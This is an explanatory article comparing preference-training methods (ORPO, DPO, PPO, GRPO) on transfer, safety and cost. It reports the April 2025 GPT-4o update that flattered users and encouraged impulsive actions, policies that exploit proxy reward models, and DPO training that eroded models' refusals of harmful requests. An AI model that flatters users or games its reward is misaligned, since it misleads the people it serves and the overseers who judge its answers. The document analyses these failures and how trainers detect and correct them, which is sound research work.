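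| Training | Llama, Reddit | Llama, news | OLMo, Reddit | OLMo, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 45.0 | 16.0 | 41.8 | 39.1 |
| SFT only | 59.6 | 36.1 | 43.1 | 39.0 |
| ORPO | 61.0 | 35.3 | 67.3 | 54.0 |
| KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 | 40.9 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 40.7 | 41.7 |
| PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | 48.2 | 41.7 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 51.1 | 42.8 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods specialize too much in the source domain, while online reinforcement learning transfers better. The Llama results fit this conclusion, since PPO and GRPO did far better than ORPO on news, and GRPO did almost as well there as on Reddit. The proposed reason is that every step of training on fixed preferences reinforces whatever distinguishes the source data.

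The OLMo results do not fit this conclusion, since ORPO beat PPO and GRPO on news by more than 11 points, and DPO and KTO barely changed the model. Even on Llama, the conclusion depends on comparing the gaps between the two domains instead of the scores. DPO's gap was 32 points, yet its news score was nearly as high as PPO's. PPO did better on news than on Reddit partly because its Reddit score fell to 44.3%, from the SFT model's 59.6%. The researchers attribute this partly to PPO's instability.

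On Llama, ORPO scores within 1.5 points of the SFT model in both domains. This is close to what one would expect from its loss, because the team used a λ of 0.1, at which the SFT term accounts for nearly all of the training signal. But with the same λ on OLMo, ORPO scored 15 to 24 points higher than SFT, so the weight of the SFT term cannot fully explain the Llama result.

The differences were smaller on the forum questions. On Llama, the judge preferred the answers from ORPO, PPO and GRPO to the human ones 58–62% of the time on cooking questions, about as often as it preferred the pretrained model's answers. On OLMo, PPO and GRPO stayed at that level, but ORPO fell to 48%.

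The judge may have missed some failures here. When asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, a model trained with DPO on the engineers' answers gave a lecture on fat, smoke and fire risk. When Karouzos and colleagues told the judge to consider culinary style, models trained only on the engineers' forum lost 3 to 4 points.

### Synthetic labels raise scores and narrow the answers

The training data often mattered more than the method. Besides training only on the source domain, the team tried three ways of adapting a model to the target domain. Two changed only the SFT data, using human-written summaries from either both domains or news alone, and kept the Reddit preferences. In the third, the larger Llama 3.3 70B wrote new responses to target prompts. The team used these as the chosen responses and the original human-written texts as the rejected ones, for both SFT and preference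 training.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on news articles. Diversity here measures how much 16 summaries of the same article differ in meaning.

| Training data | Win rate: ORPO | PPO | GRPO | Diversity: ORPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit only | 35.3 | 59.7 | 58.8 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| SFT on Reddit and news, Reddit preferences | 57.0 | 58.1 | 60.7 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
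| SFT on news, Reddit preferences | 57.1 | 60.1 | 63.1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Synthetic news preferences | 82.4 | 61.4 | 80.2 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Adding ordinary news summaries to the SFT stage, without any preference labels for news, reduced ORPO's deficit against PPO from 24 points to 1. A team that knows what kind of prompts to expect could therefore avoid most of ORPO's weakness in this test by collecting some good examples, and would gain little by switching to PPO.

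Synthetic preferences raised ORPO's win rate to 82.4%, and a tenth of the data gave 82.6%. Plain SFT on the synthetic responses reached 83.4%, higher than any preference method, so the gain came from the teacher's responses rather than from comparing them with the rejected ones. The subject of the responses mattered as well as their quality. DPO scored 78.5% on news when trained on synthetic data about news, but 62.9% when trained on synthetic data about Reddit posts.

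These win rates probably overstate the gain in quality. In a sample of 200 pairs, GPT-5-nano preferred the teacher's news summary to the human one 96.5% of the time, so a model could score well by copying the teacher's style. Many models did copy it. About 10% of the summaries from a DPO model with synthetic training followed one template, beginning with "The article discusses" and continuing with what the author argues or recommends. The teacher used the template about as often, while human writers and models trained on Reddit used it in about 0.2% of summaries. The judge evaluated one summary at a time, so it could not detect the repetition.

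ORPO's diversity score dropped from 0.32 to 0.08, and SFT, DPO and KTO all fell to 0.07. PPO and GRPO stayed above 0.2. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that training on the policy's own responses, together with the KL penalty, kept these two models from settling into the teacher's templates. GRPO's result is better evidence for this than PPO's, because GRPO kept some variety while nearly matching ORPO's win rate. PPO's win rate was 21 points lower than ORPO's, so PPO may have stayed varied only because it had learned less from the teacher.

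However, online training did not always preserve diversity. With Reddit data alone, SFT scored 0.46 for diversity, ORPO 0.32 and PPO 0.21, the lowest of all the methods. The earlier research that Janiak and colleagues set out to extend had likewise found that RLHF makes answers less varied than SFT does, though it handles unfamiliar prompts better. In both studies ORPO kept at least as much variety as DPO, whereas it kept less in Hong and colleagues' own test.

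### Two opposite results for PPO's safety

For the safety task, Karouzos and colleagues trained on PKU-SafeRLHF pairs about cybercrime and tested on requests about violence and physical harm. The score is the percentage of answers that OpenAI's moderation model did not flag as unsafe. The PPO figures below are for models whose SFT stage covered both kinds of request. With that SFT stage, ORPO scored at most about 2 points lower than shown.

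| Training | Llama, cybercrime | Llama, violence | OLMo, cybercrime | OLMo, violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 38 | 33 | 36 | 48 |
| ORPO | 55 | 47 | 48 | 42 |
| GRPO | 44 | 40 | 46 | 47 |
| PPO | 40 | 44 | 37 | 50 |

None of these models is safe. ORPO did better than GRPO and PPO on Llama, but the results on OLMo are mixed. ORPO's scores on violence are somewhat lower than those Janiak and colleagues found on unfamiliar requests, where LLaMA-7B avoided a harmful answer 50–61% of the time. In the same comparison, PPO scored 44–50% in one study and 82–99.6% in the other.

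One likely reason is the data. Janiak and colleagues used only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. Karouzos and colleagues say their pairs were labelled for relative safety and do not mention removing pairs with two unsafe responses. The "chosen" response in such a pair is only the less harmful one, and ORPO's SFT term would train the model to reproduce it. Removing such pairs made Xu and colleagues' DPO model safer.

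The cybercrime scores support this explanation. Models trained with ORPO gave safe answers to only about half of the cybercrime requests, even though they had trained on that domain. In the other study, ORPO-trained models answered just 7.4% of familiar harmful requests. The main problem was therefore that the models had not learned to be safe in the first place, and poor transfer to violence added to it. When the teacher wrote safe responses for the target domain, OLMo trained with ORPO scored 99% on cybercrime and 96% on violence.

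ORPO's SFT term also did best on the synthetic data. OLMo was about as safe after SFT alone on the teacher's responses as it was after adding ORPO, whereas adding DPO lowered its scores to 75% on cybercrime and 63% on violence. When the chosen responses are consistently safe, the SFT term seems to protect what the model has learned, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the term inherently harms safety.

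Poor pairs cannot fully explain PPO's results, although they would also produce a poor reward model. With synthetic data, PPO started from the SFT version of OLMo that was safe on 99.8% of cybercrime requests. After PPO, the model scored 12.35 points lower on cybercrime than on violence, so its cybercrime score was at most 87.65%. GRPO started from the same model and used the same data for its reward model, but it stayed above 95% in both domains. Something in the PPO stage must have undone the earlier safety training.

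The gap between the cybercrime and violence scores is another sign of a fault. The pretrained OLMo scored 12.28 points lower on cybercrime than on violence. SFT closed or reversed this gap, but after PPO it was between 11.9 and 12.9 points in all four training settings. PPO may have driven the model back to its original behaviour every time, or the runs may have started from the pretrained model by mistake. Either way, these figures are weak evidence of how safe a well-run PPO would be. The two studies also used quite different PPO settings, with a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ in the first and 1 × 10⁻⁶ in the second.

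The tests differed as well. The LLaMA-7B study trained on a broad range of harms, so its "unfamiliar" requests came from new datasets but probably covered many of the same subjects. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that familiar and unfamiliar requests are hard to separate cleanly in safety data. Training on cybercrime and testing on violence is a stricter test of whether a model has learned to refuse harmful requests in general. The scoring methods also differed. The moderation model sorts text into fixed categories of harmful content, while the Llama judge compared each answer with a safe reference. Nobody has scored the same answers with both.

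The second study eases one doubt about the first, which started ORPO from an SFT checkpoint. On OLMo, the starting point made almost no difference to ORPO's safety scores, which were 47.0% and 42.7% from the pretrained model and 47.7% and 41.9% from an SFT model. KTO was far more sensitive to the starting point. On Llama, it scored 70.5% on violence from the pretrained model but 35.5% after SFT on cybercrime data, a wider gap than any between ORPO, GRPO and PPO in the safety table.

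## Flattery in GPT-4o: what happens when either method is pushed too far

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. Its responses also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday, April 24, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

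OpenAI trains its chat models with SFT and then with reinforcement learning on several reward signals. These reward answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and that users like. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

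A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while users' votes give them 0.2 and 1.0. If the votes count half as much as the primary signal, the candid answer scores higher, 1.1 to 0.9. If they count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.4 to 1.2. Changing only the weight on the votes makes training favor the flattering answer.

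OpenAI published no experiment that isolates the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. In its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the flattery on too much focus on short-term feedback and described learning from these votes as a normal part of its training, so it is unclear how new their use was. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on InstructGPT, understood the update as the first to use them as an additional reward. In remarks reproduced in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, he called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

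The tests before release missed the problem partly because they relied on signals similar to those used in training. OpenAI had given the new model to a small number of users and compared their votes, preferences and usage with those for the old one, and the users seemed to like it. But if people tend to approve of flattery, a model trained on their approval will also do well in a test that measures approval. The automated tests looked good too, but none of those used to decide on a release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

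OpenAI later added tests for flattery to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over issues such as deception or personality, even when user tests look good, and planned a trial phase for volunteers. In its first account, it had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when collecting feedback.

### A large reward model in place of people

Neither account contains measurements of how the flattery grew during training. Measuring this takes a lot of human labor, because people have to judge the model's answers at many points along the way. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team used 90,000 of them to train smaller "proxy"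 reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy to maximize a proxy's score while they tracked the gold model's score.

The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. This is overoptimization. To describe it, Gao and colleagues used the distance d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

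R(d) = d (α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and this β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. The starting policy scores zero. Setting the derivative of R to zero gives α − β log d − β = 0, so the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where its value is βd. The score returns to zero at e times that distance.

The paper shows the fitted constants only in plots, so the following table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.4.

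| Distance d | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 (the peak) | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12 | 144 | 0.07 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

Past a KL divergence of about 148, this policy is worse than the one it started from. Larger proxies had a lower β and about the same α. Reducing β in the example from 0.4 to 0.35 raises the peak score by a quarter and doubles the KL divergence at which the peak occurs.

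Gao and colleagues offer two explanations for the shape of the curve. A proxy's score contains some noise, so a policy that maximizes it partly selects for responses that score too high by chance. If the noise has half the variance of the true quality, only two-thirds of an apparent improvement is real. Simple noise like this slows progress but never reverses it. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after the policy's answers have become far too long.

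One of their examples comes from best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which it scored much higher (0.90 against 0.23). The gold model gave the sponge 0.48 and the tornado −0.34. From 30,000 answers, the proxy picked a sentence about potholes, which the gold model wrongly scored above the sponge, at 0.55. Tracking the gold score can therefore reveal errors that the proxy adds, but not errors that the gold model shares.

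A KL penalty raised the policy's proxy score at a given distance without changing its gold score, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. The team warned that this result might depend on their PPO settings. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a better gold score and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

More data helped if it was new. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not raise the gold score, but training on 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially.

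### A limit set by the number of comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a given number of comparisons can take a policy. In their mathematical model, the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons involves at most 2M responses and contains no information about any others. The best of n such draws lies about σ√(2 log n) above the average, which limits what the data can contribute. The KL divergence K from the starting policy sets another limit, σ√(2K). Together,

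gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p at 1, increasing the dataset from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit from the data from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Five hundred times the data thus buys an increase of 37%. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further cannot raise the limit and leaves more room for error.

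They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the predicted growth with √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score. Growth with log M explained nearly as much, 99.0%, while growth in proportion to M explained 57.1%. The pattern held slightly less closely when they drew the labels at random with odds that depended on the quality gap, which changed a third of the labels.

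The limit does not depend on how a method uses the comparisons, so it would apply to ORPO as much as to RLHF. But it assumes that knowing the quality of one response reveals nothing about another, and real networks generalize between similar responses. ORPO also learns from the text of the chosen responses, not just from which response was preferred. The experiments selected or reweighted responses that an existing model had written, and did not train any policies.

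### The same rise and fall without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO overoptimizes even though it has no reward model score to exploit. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a method that stops pushing a pair apart once the gap is large enough. They tried each method with seven strengths of the pull towards the reference model and used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with human-written ones.

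As the policies moved away from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. When the pull toward the reference model was weak, most runs peaked only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost at once, while IPO on the largest model hardly deteriorated at all. The formula from Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well.

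For a given model size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the policy ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate, so these usual training statistics were little help in predicting the decline. Correcting for length during training did not prevent it. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this humped curve as common among direct methods.

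None of these experiments included ORPO. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the weakness seen in the earlier three-response examples, where DPO's loss reaches its minimum even though the policy favours a response it should avoid. Conflicting labels can have the same effect. If one labeller prefers the first of three responses to the second and another prefers the reverse, the loss is equally low whether the policy always writes the third or divides its answers evenly between the first two.

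ORPO's SFT term again removes the problem. Each of the first two responses is chosen in one of the pairs, so the complete ORPO loss reaches its minimum only when the policy writes each of them half the time.

This rules out one route to overoptimization, but ORPO can still fit its dataset too closely. The weaker maths scores at a λ of 1.0 in the tests by Hong and colleagues may be a sign of that. Distance from the starting policy would also be less informative for one-stage ORPO, because the pretrained model cannot yet follow instructions and has to change a lot before its answers are any good.

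### When the chosen responses lose probability

DPO can make even the chosen responses much less likely. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found a sharp fall in the probability of both chosen and rejected responses that had been very likely before training.

The chosen responses normally lose some probability during DPO. Trainers often run SFT on these responses first, so the reference model writes similar text. The average of log(policy/reference) over the chosen responses is then approximately the average over the reference model's own responses, which equals minus the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy. KL divergence is never negative, so almost any change in the policy lowers this average. In the experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, the win rate improved as the chosen responses lost probability, and fell only after they had lost too much.

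The argument applies to the two-stage version of ORPO that Gorbatovski and colleagues found best for chat, which runs SFT on the chosen responses and then trains on the preference term alone. It does not apply to one-stage ORPO, which starts from a model that has not yet learned the chosen responses.

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) likewise found in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that keeping the chosen responses likely does not guarantee better answers. They trained chat models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss (a close relative of SLiC) that had an extra term to support the chosen responses. The models that gave those responses the highest probability often did not win the most comparisons. High probability was associated with better recall of facts, and slightly lower probability with more varied answers and better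 results on new prompts.

They also identified two warning signs that the decline has gone too far. One is a drop in the total probability of the ten most likely next tokens, which makes the text more random. The other is that entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over those ten tokens, starts to fall after rising. The tests did not cover ORPO, whose SFT term makes the opposite error more likely, imitating the chosen responses too closely.

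The consequences depend on where the lost probability goes. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

They explain this by how a model chooses words. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden state, and scores each possible next token by multiplying the hidden state with a list of numbers for that token. Suppose each list has one entry, with −3 for "Never", −2 for "No" and 2 for "Yes". To favour "No" over "Never", DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of (−2) − (−3), which is +1. A move of one unit lowers the score of "Never" by 3 and that of "No" by 2, but raises the score of "Yes" by 2. This widens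 the gap between "No" and "Never" as intended, but also makes "Yes" more likely.

The same example also applies to ORPO's loss. Raising the log-probability of a token moves the hidden state by the token's number minus the average number under the policy. If "No" and "Never" have the probabilities from the earlier worked example, 0.368 and 0.301, and "Yes" has the remaining 0.331, the average is −0.98. Raising "No" then moves the hidden state by −1.02, and lowering "Never" moves it by +2.02, each multiplied by the strength of the push.

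| Loss | Push up on "No" | Push down on "Never" | Movement of the hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (per unit of push) | 1 | 1 | +1.00, towards "Yes" |
| ORPO's preference term alone | 0.67 | 0.61 | +0.54, towards "Yes" |
| Complete ORPO loss, λ = 1.0 | 1.67 | 0.61 | −0.48, towards "No" |
| Complete ORPO loss, λ = 0.1 | 1.07 | 0.06 | −0.97, towards "No" |

In this example it is the SFT term that protects ORPO. Without that term, ORPO would make much the same mistake as DPO.

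The mistake can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most harmful requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a refusal counted as better than an answer that complied. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so a reward model picked the preferred one. Training with DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. As with "No" and "Never", the two responses were too similar, and training shifted probability to answers that complied.

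Adding an SFT term to DPO's loss prevented the drop. This is the closest test of ORPO's design, although it kept DPO's reference model, and Razin and colleagues leave ORPO itself to future work. Removing the most similar pairs worked even better. To find them, the team added up the hidden states over each response and calculated

similarity = (sum for chosen) · (sum for rejected) − |sum for chosen|²

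They also adjusted the result for length. Training with DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest values raised the refusal rate more than the SFT term did. Calculating the measure takes one pass of the data through the model, so ORPO users could also apply it before training.

The SFT term has a cost, which follows from the analysis by Yuan and colleagues. With the same symbols as before (a and b for the pushes, g_w and g_l for the gradients),

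change in the rejected log-probability ≈ step size × ( a g_w · g_l − b |g_l|² )

A larger a makes the chosen response more likely, but if the two responses are similar, it makes the rejected one more likely too. With the numbers from the worked example, the rejected response becomes less likely only if g_w · g_l is less than 6% of |g_l|² at a λ of 0.1, or less than 36% at a λ of 1.0. With DPO, the limit is 100%. Someone who mainly wants to stop a model from writing certain text therefore has a reason to use a higher λ, or to choose rejected responses that share little wording with the chosen ones.

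### Flawed labels and faulty reward models

Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment covers only the mismatch between a reward model and its labels, not flaws in the labels themselves, which every method inherits. If ChatGPT's users gave flattering answers a thumbs-up, a reward model that favored flattery would have matched their votes accurately, and an ORPO dataset built from the same votes would contain flattery among its chosen responses.

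A method's settings determine how strongly it amplifies such a bias. Suppose two versions of an answer differ only in that one opens with praise for the user. Voters prefer the version with praise 60% of the time, and the starting policy opens 10% of its answers with praise. A perfectly trained reward model then scores the version with praise higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The optimal policy under RLHF multiplies the starting policy's odds of praise by exp(0.41/β), and DPO has the same optimum.

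With ORPO, the SFT term alone would bring the model's share of praise to 60%, matching the chosen responses. The preference term pushes the share higher because voters choose praise 10 points more often than an even split. For long answers, the two terms balance when the share is about 0.6 + 0.1λ/(1 − P), where P is again the geometric mean of the token probabilities, here 0.37.

| Training | Answers that open with praise |
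|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10% |
| RLHF or DPO, β = 1 | 14% |
| RLHF or DPO, β = 0.1 | 86% |
| Complete ORPO loss, λ = 0.1 | 62% |
| Complete ORPO loss, λ = 1.0 | 76% |
| ORPO's preference term alone | almost 100% |

These figures assume unlimited data and training that reaches the optimum, so real models would differ, but they still show why neither method is safer in general. RLHF with a strong KL penalty stays close to a starting policy that seldom flattered, while a weak penalty lets a slight preference for flattery make the model flatter often. ORPO at a low λ stays near the share of flattering responses in the data, whatever the starting policy did. The preference term alone would keep pushing the model toward flattery until training stopped.

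RLHF can amplify flattery even when the labels are sound. If the chosen answers tend to be a little warmer than the rejected ones, a reward model may give its highest scores to answers far warmer than any in the data, and PPO will then train the policy toward them. ORPO's SFT term instead pulls the policy back to the warmth of the chosen answers. DPO falls between the two. It has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues found that its implicit reward can rely on a simple feature such as length, especially in small models.

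OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o case don't show how much each kind of error contributed. The company says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, which is a fault in the labels, but it doesn't say whether a reward model trained on that feedback exaggerated the tendency.

### Finding and correcting a bad reward

Trainers can check a separate reward model for this fault in advance, using pairs of answers that differ only in flattery. The model's general accuracy is a less reliable check. Gao and colleagues found only weak evidence that proxy reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs are equally robust to optimization.

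Trainers can also combine several reward models in an ensemble and reward a response only if all of them score it highly. If three models give a strange answer 0.9, 0.8 and −0.4, using the lowest score removes the incentive to write it. Aouad and colleagues list ensembles among the methods that can reduce the harm from overoptimization. An ensemble works when its members make different mistakes, but models trained on the same biased votes would probably all reward flattery, so an ensemble offers little protection against faults in the labels.

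If a signal proves harmful, trainers can lower its weight and train the policy again without collecting new labels. In the made-up example at the start of this section, any weight below 0.75 for the votes makes the candid answer score highest again. With ORPO, trainers would have to change which responses count as chosen or remove pairs, because the verdicts are built into the dataset. OpenAI had separate signals and still released the flattering model, because it had no release test that would have shown that the weights needed changing. As an emergency repair, it edited the system prompt and then went back to the old version.

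Fresh comparisons of the policy's latest answers can correct a reward model more thoroughly. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β d log k to the final gold score. In the numerical example above, four rounds would add about 2.5 to the peak score of 1.79. Gao and colleagues had not tested this estimate, which assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. Each round requires new labels.

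Replacing learned rewards with automatic checks, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, avoids some of these problems. A rule that compares a maths answer with the correct one doesn't reward flattery. But it rewards a lucky guess as much as a valid proof, and no such rule exists to decide whether a reply to an upset user is honest and kind. GPT-4o's flattery arose in replies of this latter kind, where the added reward came from people's votes.

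ORPO can also use automatic checks, by marking responses that pass as chosen. If a response reaches a correct answer through faulty reasoning, the policy would then be trained to imitate that reasoning. But the chosen responses are easy to inspect before training. A team can count how many open with praise or contain a known error, and at a low λ that share is a fair first estimate of how often the model will do the same.

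## What model builders chose, and what each method costs

Hong and colleagues designed ORPO partly to save memory and computing time. How much it saves depends on the version of DPO or RLHF used for comparison, because software can eliminate some of those methods' extra memory use and computation.

### Memory for a model with 7 billion parameters

Training a network takes about eight times as much memory as storing it. In a common setup, each parameter that training changes needs 16 bytes: 2 for its working value, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the value, and 8 for two running averages that the Adam optimizer uses to set the size of each step. A parameter in a frozen network needs only the 2 bytes for its value. A network with 7 billion parameters therefore takes 112 GB to train and 14 GB when frozen.

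| Method | Trained networks | Frozen networks | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | policy | none | 112 GB |
| DPO | policy | reference | 126 GB |
| DPO, reference probabilities computed in advance | policy | none | 112 GB |
| GRPO with automatic checks, no KL penalty | policy | none | 112 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | policy | reference, reward | 140 GB |
| PPO | policy, value | reference, reward | 252 GB |

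These totals leave out the memory needed for text generation and for activations, the intermediate results that training stores to compute gradients. ORPO uses 11% less memory than standard DPO and 56% less than PPO. The value model accounts for 112 of the 140 GB that PPO needs beyond ORPO's total, so GRPO, which has no value model, comes much closer to ORPO in memory use.

The PPO figure assumes four networks of equal size, but the reward and value models can be smaller. InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters, while its reward and value models had 6 billion each. By the same accounting, PPO would need about 3,260 GB for these models, only 16% more than the 2,800 GB for the policy alone. The reference model accounts for three-quarters of the difference.

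DPO can train without keeping the reference model in memory. The reference model and the responses in a fixed dataset don't change, so the model's probability for each response has to be computed only once. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for DPO in the company's TRL library, describes an option that does this before training starts. For the roughly 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, the stored results would take up less than a megabyte. The option doesn't work if the software streams the dataset or updates the reference model during training. PPO and GRPO can't use this method because the policy generates their responses during training.

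Low-rank adapters (LoRA) shrink the gaps further. They leave the original weights frozen and train small matrices added to them. A 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million entries. A rank-16 adapter for it consists of a 4,096 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 4,096 matrix, which together have 131,072 entries, less than 1% as many. If the adapters for a 7B model have 40 million parameters, training takes 14 GB of memory for the frozen weights and 0.64 GB for the adapters. With LoRA, DPO needs no second copy of the model, because switching the adapters off restores the starting model. ORPO therefore has no memory advantage from lacking a reference model.

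PPO can also share one frozen network between several sets of adapters. Hugging Face's *TRL* lists a March 2023 guide titled "Fine-tuning 20B LLMs with RLHF on a 24GB consumer GPU". At 8 bits per weight, 20 billion parameters take up 20 GB. QLoRA also uses adapters but typically stores each weight in 4 bits, so the weights of a 7B model would take up about 3.5 GB.

### Passes through the network and time spent writing

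ORPO needs half as many forward passes as DPO but saves only about 25% of the computation, because both methods also run a backward pass, which computes the gradient, for both responses. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. If a forward pass for one response takes 1 unit, ORPO uses 2 units on forward passes and 4 on backward passes for each pair, for a total of 6. DPO uses another 2 on the reference model, for a total of 8.

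The measured saving on Mistral 7B was more than half, probably because ORPO freed memory for larger batches. Computing the reference probabilities in advance would free the same memory for DPO. Over three passes through the data, DPO would then use 20 units of compute per pair and ORPO 18.

A separate SFT stage adds 3 units of compute for each chosen response, half of what one pass of ORPO uses. Gorbatovski and colleagues gained 9 points on AlpacaEval by adding this stage to ORPO and dropping the SFT term from its loss, so the extra compute is modest relative to the improvement.

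PPO takes more compute per response than ORPO, even without counting the compute used to generate the response. If all the networks are the same size and one forward pass counts as 1 unit, PPO uses 3 units to run the reward, reference and value models, 3 to train the policy and 3 to train the value model. The total is 9 units per response, compared with 3 for ORPO.

Writing the responses can take longer than everything else. A model has to finish each token before it can start the next, so a 300-token response takes 300 passes, and each pass reads all the weights from memory. An Nvidia H100, a GPU widely used for training, reads about 3.35 terabytes per second. With 14 GB of weights, each token takes at least 4.2 milliseconds and the whole response about 1.25 seconds. When the response is already written, the model can process all 300 tokens at once, in roughly a hundredth of a second.

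Trainers read the weights less often by generating many responses together, since one reading then serves all of them. But the model has to keep intermediate results for every earlier token of every response. In Llama-2 7B, these take about half a megabyte per token. A batch of 512 responses, as many as InstructGPT's policy generated per round, would need about 80 GB at 300 tokens each, which is all the memory on an H100. Newer models store several times less per token, but long reasoning can make responses long enough to offset that saving.

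Response lengths also vary, and the update can't start until the longest response in a batch is finished. If most end after 500 tokens and one runs to 8,000, the long one delays the update. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) describes this as a limit of its usual GRPO loop, which generates, scores and updates in sequence. The company has an early version that generates continuously on some GPUs while training on others, as some other libraries already do. The policy may then learn from responses written by a slightly older version of itself, so the software has to track which version wrote each response.

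ORPO and DPO still need generated answers. Somebody had to produce the answers in UltraFeedback and pay for GPT-4 to rate them, but that happened once, and every team that has since trained on the dataset has reused those answers and ratings.

### Zephyr-ORPO: 7,000 pairs and 1.3 hours

Hong and colleagues tested ORPO on models of up to 7 billion parameters and left larger ones to future work. In April 2024, Hugging Face, the data company Argilla and the Korean university KAIST, where ORPO was developed, released a much larger model trained with ORPO, Zephyr-ORPO-141B-A35B. It is built on Mixtral-8x22B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The "A35B" in the name was meant to give the number of active parameters, but a correction by lewtun, *Fix active number of params in model card*, puts it at 39 billion out of 141 billion.

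The training data were about 7,000 multi-turn conversations with synthetic answers that language models had scored. According to Hugging Face's *Model Card for Zephyr 141B-A35B*, the team made three passes through them with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and batches of 32, or about 660 updates. Training took 1.3 hours on 32 H100s, or about 42 GPU-hours, which would cost about $125 at $3 per GPU-hour.

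Memory was probably the tighter constraint. All 141 billion parameters must be in memory, even though only 39 billion are active for each token. At 16 bytes each, they take 2,256 GB, and 32 H100s with 80 GB each have 2,560 GB. A reference model would add 282 GB and leave only 22 GB across all the GPUs for activations, which is far too little. DPO would have needed more GPUs, or reference probabilities computed in advance. PPO with four networks of this size would need at least 64 GPUs before generating any text. The model card doesn't report actual memory use, so these figures use the same assumptions as the 7B estimate.

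The team compared the model with two other mixture-of-experts chat models. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and AGIEval consists of questions from exams written for people.

| Model | MT-Bench | IFEval | BBH | AGIEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-ORPO | 8.17 | 65.06 | 58.96 | 44.16 |
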